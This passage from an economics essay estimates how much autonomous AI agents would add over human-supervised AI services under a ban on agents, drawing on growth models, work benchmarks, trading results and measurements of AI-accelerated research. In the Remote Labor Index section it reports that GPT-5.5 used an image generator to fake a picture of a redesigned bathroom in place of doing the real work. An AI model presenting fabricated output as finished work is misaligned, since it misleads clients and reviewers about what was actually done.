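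Korinek's view has held up better so far, at least for work on a computer. The dispute affects the gap in value between agents and supervised services more than the total. Acemoglu's hard tasks are mostly the ones that are hard to check, and Catalini and colleagues expected agents to have their largest advantage over supervised services on those tasks. A forecast that leaves them out may include a fair amount of the value of supervised services but very little of what agents would add.

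Forecasters also disagree about how quickly institutions will let firms use technology that works. The OECD's economists give more weight to regulation, licensing and liability, while those at Goldman Sachs expect investors to pay for whatever earns a return. Some of these constraints narrow the value gap between agents and the services that a ban would still allow. If medical law already requires a doctor to sign off a diagnosis, an agent can do no more than a service could, so the hospital loses nothing if agents are banned.

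A third disagreement is about whether AI can automate innovation itself, which would raise growth for much longer than a one-off saving on wages.

Doubts about the technology only partly explain economists' caution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, experts expected the American economy to grow only about 4% a year, far below Korinek and Suh's 18%.

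### Bottleneck tasks

Bottlenecks are the most likely limit on the gains from AI agents. If AI designs chairs for free, a furniture company still can't sell more chairs than its workshop can build. The growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of the whole economy on this idea. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that in their model, output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

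A simplified calculation shows how such a slow start can lead to an explosion. Suppose AI makes a share a of all work free, and people move to the remaining work. Let σ (sigma) measure how easily buyers can replace the output of one task with that of another, where 0 means not at all. For any σ below 1, output can grow at most by a factor of

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of work that AI makes free | Maximum output, σ = 0 | Maximum output, σ = 0.5 |
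|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× |

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law applied to an economy instead of a single job. The gains are small at first, even though AI is infinitely good at the tasks it does, and become large as AI takes over the last bottlenecks.

According to the blog post, Jones and Tonetti's model explains past automation well but is unlikely to change the minds of AI optimists. They fitted it to roughly the forty years before the recent progress in AI. They left out digital workers that firms could add as they add machines, and they assumed that new ideas improve all tasks equally, whereas real companies would aim their research at their bottlenecks. These are good reasons to distrust the date of 2100, but the bottlenecks will remain unless AI or the inventions it makes possible can do those tasks.

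A ban on agents would add a bottleneck, since no technology could take over the approval that the law reserves for people. How much this matters depends on the other bottlenecks. Suppose σ is 0, approval takes up 5% of all work, and AI cannot do another 40% because it is physical or depends on personal contact. Output can then rise to at most 2.2 times its current level with services and 2.5 times with agents, so agents add about an eighth. If AI later learns to do most of that 40%, leaving only 5% of all work that it cannot do besides approval, the limits become 10 times and 20 times, and agents double output. The value gap could therefore stay modest for years and then widen quickly, even if the law and the time that approval takes do not change.

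### What AI can do unaided

Forecasts of replacement assume that AI can finish a job without help, and benchmarks now test whether it can. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the most demanding benchmark of ordinary commercial work in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and include 3D models, architectural plans, videos and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

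When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise came because the testers raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI agent to criticise the work until it improved. Anthropic has since released two successors to Fable 5, so the best current agent would probably score higher.

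Even a 15.8% success rate would be a poor basis for an unsupervised business. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 allowed on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the average project paid $633. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and an agent that took only the kinds of work it was good at would do much better, but it would need a way to check whether each result was acceptable.

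The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the finished files and inspected them as a client would. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators passed 8.3%. If a firm had delivered everything the judge approved, more than half of those projects would have been unacceptable. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, but a reviewer had to open the model to see that. For most of this work, then, skipping the human check would destroy value, and the value gap is small or even negative.

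AI models do far better on GDPval, a set of office tasks from OpenAI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, averaging seven hours' work each. For 220 of the tasks, experts compared AI and human work without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* tests newer models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led that ranking in late November 2026, but it compares models with one another, not with people.

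The same model, GPT-5.5, did at least as well as a professional on 85% of one set of tasks and 6% of the other. Differences in the work explain much of this gap. GDPval asks mostly for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and the request contains all the context. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real jobs people often have to work out what the task is, and that models did worse when they received less context. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole digital job.

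A task with a written brief, a fixed end and a person judging the result is a bounded service, even if the AI works alone for a day in between. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that experts could save time and money, compared with working alone, by asking a model for a result, reviewing it, trying again if necessary and doing the job by hand if the result still wasn't good enough. All of this would be legal under a ban on agents. Better scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index therefore raise the value of legal services too. They widen the value gap only when results become so reliable that the final check is no longer worth making.

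Results on longer work suggest that few jobs have reached that point. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks, and the best agent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%. Its average score was 77.4%, so it probably did most of the work on many tasks that it failed. Nearly correct work is valuable to a supervised service because a person can finish it, but an agent that has already sent it to the customer may earn nothing. Agents are improving quickly, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of work across business software, compared with 18.1% for the company's previous leading model.

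METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's autonomy by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its tasks come mostly from software, where longer jobs tend to be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index, but it fitted badly because success did not fall as projects got longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music that a professional transcribes quickly. A model that can do a day's programming alone may therefore be unable to do a day's work in many other jobs, so METR's task lengths are a poor guide to how much of the wage bill agents could take.

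### What customers already pay

Revenue is more concrete than a forecast, and it sets a rough minimum on AI's value because customers would not knowingly keep paying more than AI is worth to them. Fortune's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal. At those rates, the two companies together take in nearly $120 billion a year, although they count sales through partners differently.

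These sales make Acemoglu's estimate look low. The two companies' customers already pay them more than half of the $210 billion a year that he expected the United States to gain by about 2034. The comparison is loose because the customers are all over the world, some may be paying to experiment, and their payments are a cost that a productivity gain would have to exceed. But it suggests that firms find AI worth using on considerably more than 4.6% of tasks.

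The minimum may also be far below the true value. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 Americans were gaining $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. Many people use it for free, and competition keeps prices down for those who pay.

Revenue is a much worse guide to the value gap. The two revenue totals combine chat subscriptions, coding agents and models that other companies build into their own products. Even an exact figure for agent products would include a lot of supervised work, because many people who use a coding agent approve its steps. The furniture company might pay $250,000 a year for services that save it $4 million, or $300,000 for an agent that saves it $5 million. The agent would save the company $1 million more but add only $50,000 to the supplier's revenue.

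The extra price customers pay for autonomy would be a minimum for the value gap. That price is hard to observe, because a coding agent generally costs the same per unit of computing whether its user approves every step or lets it run. Prices may also be too low to last. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so its investors paid part of the cost of serving its customers.

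### From a forecast to a value gap

To estimate a value gap, a forecast has to compare two economies that differ only in whether agents are legal. The main forecasts describe at most one of these economies, except for RAND's growth model, which compares AI that assists people with AI that can replace them.

| Forecast | Headline figure | What the figure covers | Use in estimating the value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
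| Acemoglu | 0.66–0.71% over ten years | All AI, with savings from assisted work | A low starting point for services |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% by 2035 | Assistance and replacement together | A starting point for services, if most use is supervised |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 points a year | All AI, with one saving per task | The same |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | Replaced and assisted jobs, divided by share of tasks | None without new assumptions about approval |
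| McKinsey Global Institute | $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 | All automation, including robots | None |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% growth a year | Full automation | An upper scenario for agents, with no matching services world |
| Epoch AI | 30% growth a year by 2035 | AI replacing people | The same |

Korinek and Suh's figure is higher than Acemoglu's mostly because they expect AI to become more capable. AI services that the ban allows could also use much of that extra ability, so subtracting one row from another would not isolate the value of autonomous agents.

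A 2025 study by the International Monetary Fund comes closest to the right method because it compares the same economy, with the same AI, under two assumptions about regulation, though it covers regulation in general. According to Cunningham, its economists expected AI to raise European productivity by about 1% over five years. When they assumed that regulation halves AI's reach in the tasks, occupations and sectors it affects, the gain fell by more than 30%. This puts the cost of the rules at roughly 0.3% of output. The economists chose halving as a middle assumption, so this figure is not a reliable measurement.

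The same can be done with Acemoglu's numbers, using his $210 billion a year as the value of services in the United States. If agents raised the saving per task from 27% to only 30%, because people must still check most of the work, the value gap would be about $24 billion a year. If agents raised the saving to 40% and also doubled the number of tasks worth automating, it would be about $420 billion. Both sets of inputs are guesses compatible with the same forecast of what AI as a whole will do. Narrowing the range would take experiments in which firms do the same work with the same model, with and without compulsory approval, and measure both the time saved and the cost of mistakes.

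## What agents could earn in trading

Trading is the example writers give most often of work where AI must act without waiting for a person. Gwern and Drexler disagree about how much agents are worth in general, but both accept that high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, leaves no time for human approval. The reward also looks unusually direct, because a program that predicts prices correctly earns money without finding a client. But the total money to be made from trading is small compared with the value of labour, and most of it does not depend on autonomous agents.

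### One trader's gain and another's loss

Suppose a sawmill company announces a record order, and its shares are about to rise from $20.00 to $20.10. The trader with the fastest computer buys 10,000 shares from someone still offering them at $20.00 and gains $1,000, which the seller loses. Without this trader, the next fastest would have bought the same shares a few microseconds later, so society gains at most a correct price those few microseconds sooner.

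Some trading profit pays for something useful. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, let a pension fund sell shares without waiting for a buyer. Traders who study companies help steer investment towards good ones. But almost all the profit in the sawmill example is a transfer rather than new wealth, and an evader would want it just as much either way.

Ordinary exchange data show only who won such a race, so the total value of the races is hard to measure. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used records that also include the failed attempts. These records contained 2.2 billion messages sent between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible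 price step, but across the world's stock markets the races add up to about $5 billion a year. A blog post by the trading company Lime, *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race can last.

Other investors pay for this through slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the cost is about $5 on every $100,000 traded, and that market rules that ended the races would reduce what investors pay for liquidity by 17%. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, so an evader would be racing against specialists.

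### Why a good strategy stops paying

A profitable trade moves the price against the trader, so the return falls as more money follows the same strategy. In a simple model,

profit = q × (a − b × q)

where q is the money invested, a is the extra return on the first dollar and b is how quickly that return falls. Suppose a strategy earns an extra 10% a year on the first dollar, and the return falls by one percentage point for every $10 million invested. A single trader earns most by investing $50 million. Investing $100 million would earn nothing extra at all.

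Competition has the same effect. The table shows what happens if several traders find the strategy and each invests the amount that earns it the most, given what the others invest.

| Traders using the strategy | Each invests | Extra return | Profit for each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 5% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 4 | $20 million | 2% | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
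| 9 | $10 million | 1% | $100,000 | $900,000 |

A ban that most traders obeyed could therefore make a strategy more profitable for the few who broke it, but only if the strategy needs an agent. If bounded services can find the same pattern, legal traders will crowd into the strategy too.

Evidence from investment funds suggests that skill exists but that its total value is fairly small. In *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) multiplied each fund's abnormal return before fees by the money it managed, and found that the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year from the markets. The Investment Adviser Association's *Measuring Active Managers’ Value Added* (2019) reports that their sample covered over 6,000 stock funds between 1975 and 2011. Even if 6,000 funds had existed at once, they would have extracted only about $19 billion a year in total.

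The median fund lost about $20,000 a month on the same measure, according to the investment research site CXO Advisory, so a minority of good funds produced the positive average. Berk and van Binsbergen found that differences in skill lasted up to ten years and that investors moved money to the better funds. If returns shrink as a fund grows, that money eventually makes a skilled fund's percentage return look ordinary.

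### How much trading firms take in

Trading firms' revenue is much larger. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026) reports that non-bank trading firms took in $114 billion in 2025, 45% more than the year before. About $30 billion came from market making and $84 billion from trading and investing their own money. Banks took in another $261 billion.

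The most successful firm was Jane Street, which brought in $39.6 billion with only 3,500 employees, compared with JPMorgan's $35.8 billion, according to Sen, a Reuters reporter. But part of Jane Street's profit came from gains on stakes in private companies, including Anthropic, which an agent would not have earned by trading quickly. These gains can also reverse. Fortune (2026) reports that Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade, as the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness faltered and dragged down share prices.

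Revenue also has to cover staff, computers and exchange fees. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) reports that Citadel Securities earned about $6.5 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $12.2 billion. An evader could compete for only part of that profit, because much of it depends on large amounts of capital or on clients who send their orders to a firm they know.

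### What happened when language models traded

In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade in live markets for 17 days without human input. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that Qwen gained 22.3% and that all four American models lost money. The final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* add up to about $42,300, so together the models lost almost 30%. Each model ran once, so the contest can't show whether Qwen traded well or was lucky.

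*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test of six models on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Each model started with $10,000 of real money and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days. On the Kalshi exchange, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for opportunities, they lost only 1.1% on average over about four weeks. A newer model gained 6% there, but only over three days and with simulated money. Models that did more research did not perform better.

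Good forecasts are not enough to make money. If a contract costs 70 cents and a model also gives the event a 70% chance, the model has forecast as well as the market, but buying has no expected profit. If it trades anyway, it loses the fees and the difference between buying and selling prices. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a paper on prediction-market agents, describes a benchmark on which leading models matched the market's probabilities but did not break even.

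Some results look better. In a two-month live test in *When Agents Trade* (2025), one agent trading Tesla shares had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47. This ratio divides the return above that of a safe investment by how much the return fluctuates, and a ratio above about 2 over many years would be excellent. Two months is too short to take the figure at face value. The figure was also a standout among results for several agents and assets, and the best of many results can be high by luck. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), for example, compared 21 models. If none of them had any skill and their results were independent, there would still be a 66% chance that at least one passed a test that a model with no skill would pass 5% of the time.

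*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate beta from alpha. Beta is the part of a return that comes from moving with the market. Alpha is what remains after subtracting beta and the effect of common investing styles, such as favouring growth companies. In 91 runs, six small and mid-size models traded 56 large American stocks with a simulated $100,000. The runs covered most of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020.

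No run had a statistically significant alpha. The agents' alpha averaged -2.3% a year, with a 95% interval that extended just above zero. When Wang swapped each traded stock for a random one from the same sector, the agents' own choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, and choices made without skill would rank at the 50th. In 2026 no model averaged more than 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule gained 19.0%. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a model trades.

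The study also shows how easily a simulation can create false profits. A rule that traded on company earnings headlines made 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched news to prices by date, which let the rule trade at the 4 p.m. price on news published that evening. When the simulation used the actual publication times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

These are fairly strong reasons to doubt that an ordinary agent reading public news can beat the market, but they are weaker evidence about the best possible agent. Wang's models decided once a week, without tools or long memory, and none of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. The owner of a profitable agent would also have reason to keep it secret, so published tests probably overrepresent failures.

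### How much of this needs an autonomous agent

Computers have long traded without a person approving each order. Gwern uses high-frequency trading to illustrate how a human step limits speed. The limit is especially severe there because a race between traders may last 50 microseconds to three milliseconds, while a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. A law requiring a person to approve every order would end high-frequency trading.

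But existing algorithms have narrow goals. People at the firm decide what an algorithm may trade, how much it may risk and when it must stop, and it reacts to prices within those limits. If the law let people approve a trading rule and its limits in advance, these algorithms would stay legal, and the $5 billion from speed races would add almost nothing to the value gap. Language models would not help much in a race because they are far too slow.

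On his blog, Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey gives Gwern a similar reply. He argues that an AI can do all its learning, and make all the strategic decisions with human help, before deployment. After that, it only needs to respond to patterns in numbers while a separate process prepares an improved version. McCluskey expects this to bring the same benefits in most cases as telling an AI to maximise its long-term returns.

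For speed trading he is very likely right. Wang's results also give some support to his view for slower trading, because the models were much better at following rules than at choosing stocks. An instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets cut one model's share in stocks by 30 percentage points in all six comparisons, but no rule improved its choice of stocks. People who have a good strategy can therefore give it to a service.

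The reply is less convincing when the strategy has to change after deployment. If a pattern disappears a few days before the people in charge meet, a service can stop trading until then, but an agent could look for a new pattern. An agent could also search thousands of obscure markets for mistakes worth $40 each, too little to justify an analyst's time. Autonomy probably adds the most value in those markets, but they are too small for anyone to invest much in them.

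### The cost of having nobody watching

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its technicians had installed new software on most of its servers but missed one, which sent millions of unintended orders. Gwern sees the loss as a natural result of competition, because a high-speed firm can't stay profitable with many people in its trading process, and the few who remain may struggle to find a fault before the losses grow large.

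Requiring a person to approve each order would have prevented Knight Capital's loss, but it would also have made the firm's ordinary business impossible. An automatic cap on the firm's total position could have prevented most of the loss while barely slowing its trading. The case therefore supports strict limits, which a bounded service has by definition, more strongly than it supports human approval of every trade.

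A broad goal creates a risk that is harder to limit. Gwern writes that people want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than advice on stocks. McCluskey would not let a human-level AI choose the trading strategy, because it might not distinguish one that fails gracefully from one that collapses like Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998. Suppose an agent gains 2% in a normal month but has a 1% chance each month of losing everything. It has an 89% chance of avoiding that loss in its first year, in which case its owner would see steady gains totaling 27% and no sign of danger.

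### A small pool that could still tempt one person

Banks and other trading firms took in about $375 billion from trading worldwide in 2025. American labour income is about $17 trillion a year, some 45 times as much. If agents could earn the equivalent of 5% of that trading revenue beyond what services allowed under the ban could earn, the private value gap would be about $19 billion a year, though the 5% is a guess. To match the higher estimate for American labour, $420 billion, agents would have to earn more from trading than all these firms take in now. The gap for society would be far smaller than the private one, because other investors would lose most of what the agents gained.

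Trading can still be attractive to an individual. A trader needs only an account and some money, whereas a furniture company with an illegal agent still has to sell furniture, and someone selling an agent's office work has to find clients who won't ask how it was done. An extra 10% a year on $2 million is $200,000, which is negligible for the economy but more than most people earn.

The same 10% return on $10,000 is only $1,000, which is hardly worth committing a crime for. Even at 20% a year, $10,000 would take about 25 years to become $1 million. The people with the most to gain already have capital or manage someone else's.

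They would also struggle to tell whether their agent was any good. In Wang's tests, estimates of alpha from a year of trading typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. With that much error, an agent with a real alpha of 5% a year would need more than eight years to show a result that was clearly not luck. People decide whether to cheat based on what they expect to make, so some would break the ban for an agent that earns them nothing.

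## What agents could add in research

A discovery can make everyone richer, whereas a trading profit is mostly somebody else's loss. If the furniture company's agent invents a glue that stops timber from warping, every furniture maker can use the recipe at the same time. An hour of ordinary work can't be shared this way, because a worker can sand only one chair at a time.

Automated research could also expand much faster than human research. AI Frontiers points out that the number of human researchers depends on population, while the number of AI researchers depends on available computing power. A country needs about 25 years to raise and train a scientist, but it can build a data centre in a year or two. If AI researchers improve AI, each round of progress could speed up the next.

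### The idea-production equation

Economists who study growth often describe research with an equation like this one:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. If both exponents are 0.5, doubling the research effort raises growth by 41%, and doubling the level of technology lowers it by 29%.

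With human researchers, technology growth settles at λn/β a year, where n is the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers stops rising, progress gradually slows.

Automation changes this because R can then depend on A. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β).

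Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers contribute more than the extra difficulty takes away. If λ is smaller, progress slows even when no human is involved. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take when λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
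| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

With β at 0.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. That is impossible, so something outside the equation must eventually stop the process. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, many models of the whole economy produce growth of 20% a year or more if AI can do every task, and some also reach infinite output in a finite time. RAND's growth model has a threshold for research agents too.

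### Forecasts of a sharp speed-up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the acceleration to begin very soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather have such an AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member had given such an AI only even odds of arriving before 2029.

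In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated how much AI progress would speed up once AI could fully automate AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

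The main objection is that agents doing AI research would need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* accepts that if research needed only effort, software progress would be about as likely as not to keep accelerating itself. But AI software efficiency and the computing power used for experiments have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter.

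How much agents could add to research depends on σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. One estimate of σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If σ is the same for thinking and experiments, and each starts as half of the research input, even unlimited thinking could raise the total input only about fivefold without more computers. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such limit. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research, so its scepticism rests on an analogy with other industries.

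### What AI laboratories have measured

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

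Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. This is because, with λ at 0.5 in the equation, research effort must rise 2.9-fold to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate is fragile, though. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding, the one most relevant to Epoch AI's objection.

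A rougher calculation also suggests a substantial effect. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that standard economic models imply researchers were more than twice as productive. He put the gain below eightfold because coding is only part of their job. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

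Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29.

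Both statements could be true. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help could keep progress steady as new ideas get harder to find. But the October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it came with measurements. Together with METR's report, it suggests that AI already speeds up research considerably in at least one leading laboratory, but not yet in all.

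### Slower gains in other sciences

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said that it had shrunk. AI was producing ideas faster than many of the scientists could test them, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that it helps less in the laboratory. AI research, by contrast, takes place almost entirely on computers, which makes it unusually easy to automate.

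The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and saving time may not lead to more discoveries. In May 2026, AI Frontiers found no clear rise in American patents per researcher and no shortening of drug approval times. Such figures lag behind the research by years, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

Epoch AI expects physical work to remain an obstacle to automating research. It judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists, including just one of the five most important, needed only abstract reasoning. It concluded that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, so broad automation would come before the full automation of science. This conclusion seems right for scientists who handle tissue samples, but less so for those who write code for training AI models.

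### Why research might be worth less than ordinary work

Epoch AI also argues that AI would create more value outside research, even if it could fully automate research. Private research and development raised American productivity by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1988 to 2022, and public research added roughly as much. Output per hour grew about 1.9% a year over the same period, so research accounted for only about a fifth of the growth. The rest came from sources such as extra machines and buildings, better management and learning on the job.

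The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so AI that cut overall labour costs by 5% would save as much money as AI that did all research work for free.

These figures probably understate research's contribution to growth somewhat. Firms buy more machines partly because research has made machines better, so some of the growth credited to investment depends on earlier discoveries. In a standard growth model where capital receives a third of income, 0.4 points of growth from research eventually lead to 0.6 points of growth in output per hour, nearly a third of the total instead of a fifth. The figures also describe an economy in which researchers were scarce, so they can't show what would happen if research effort rose a hundredfold, the case the AI Futures Project and Forethought care about.

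Epoch AI's argument is more convincing about what companies will pay for in the next few years. Epoch AI agrees that a technology used only to automate research could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, and disputes only that this would be the technology's best use.

### Research with a person in charge

A ban on autonomous agents could preserve most of this value, because bounded services can do a lot of research, including AI development, as Drexler expected. Such services could have produced some of the most impressive results of 2026. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that AI had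 generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work. The AI had one defined problem, it did not need to act on the outside world, and people checked the result before publishing it. A law that required approval only for consequential actions would not have delayed the discovery.

Mathematics is the easiest case for agents because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. An agent would have a greater advantage in a long project where each result determines the next question, though people still improve the outcome there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were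 using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs AI models. At those rates, a laboratory that removed its people would produce worse research, so the value gap is still small for most projects. The gap will widen if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

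Waiting for human approval matters less when the rest of a project is slow. Suppose a project has ten stages, and in each one the AI thinks for half a day and a scientist takes half a day to approve the next step. Approval doubles the total time from five days to ten. If each stage also needs a nine-day experiment, approval lengthens the project only from 95 days to 100. Agents that don't need approval should therefore have their largest advantage in pure software research and a small one in chemistry or medicine, at least until robots speed up the experiments.

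This assumes that the law allows supervised AI research. The American bill to ban superintelligence would not allow it. A law-abiding laboratory would then lose the service as well as the agent, so an evader would gain nearly the whole value of automated AI research.

Restricting only some systems would disrupt research less than restricting all of them, because researchers can switch to others. In August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra models. The following week, their share of the computing power used for one kind of training fell by 59%, but other models made up about 85% of the drop. The research done after the switch may have been less valuable.

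### What the discoverer keeps

Most of the value of an invention goes to people other than the inventor. When a furniture company invents a better glue, for example, rivals copy it, competition lowers the price of furniture, and customers get tables that last longer. Economists call these benefits spillovers.

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, and the profits then eroded by about 20% a year. For an innovation whose benefits last indefinitely, a simplified version of the calculation is

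share kept = s × ρ / (ρ + d)

where s is the initial share, d is the rate at which profits erode and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount future money. With s at 7%, d at 20% and ρ at 9%, the share is 2.2%. If the company kept its recipe secret so well that profits eroded by only 5% a year, it would still keep just 4.5%.

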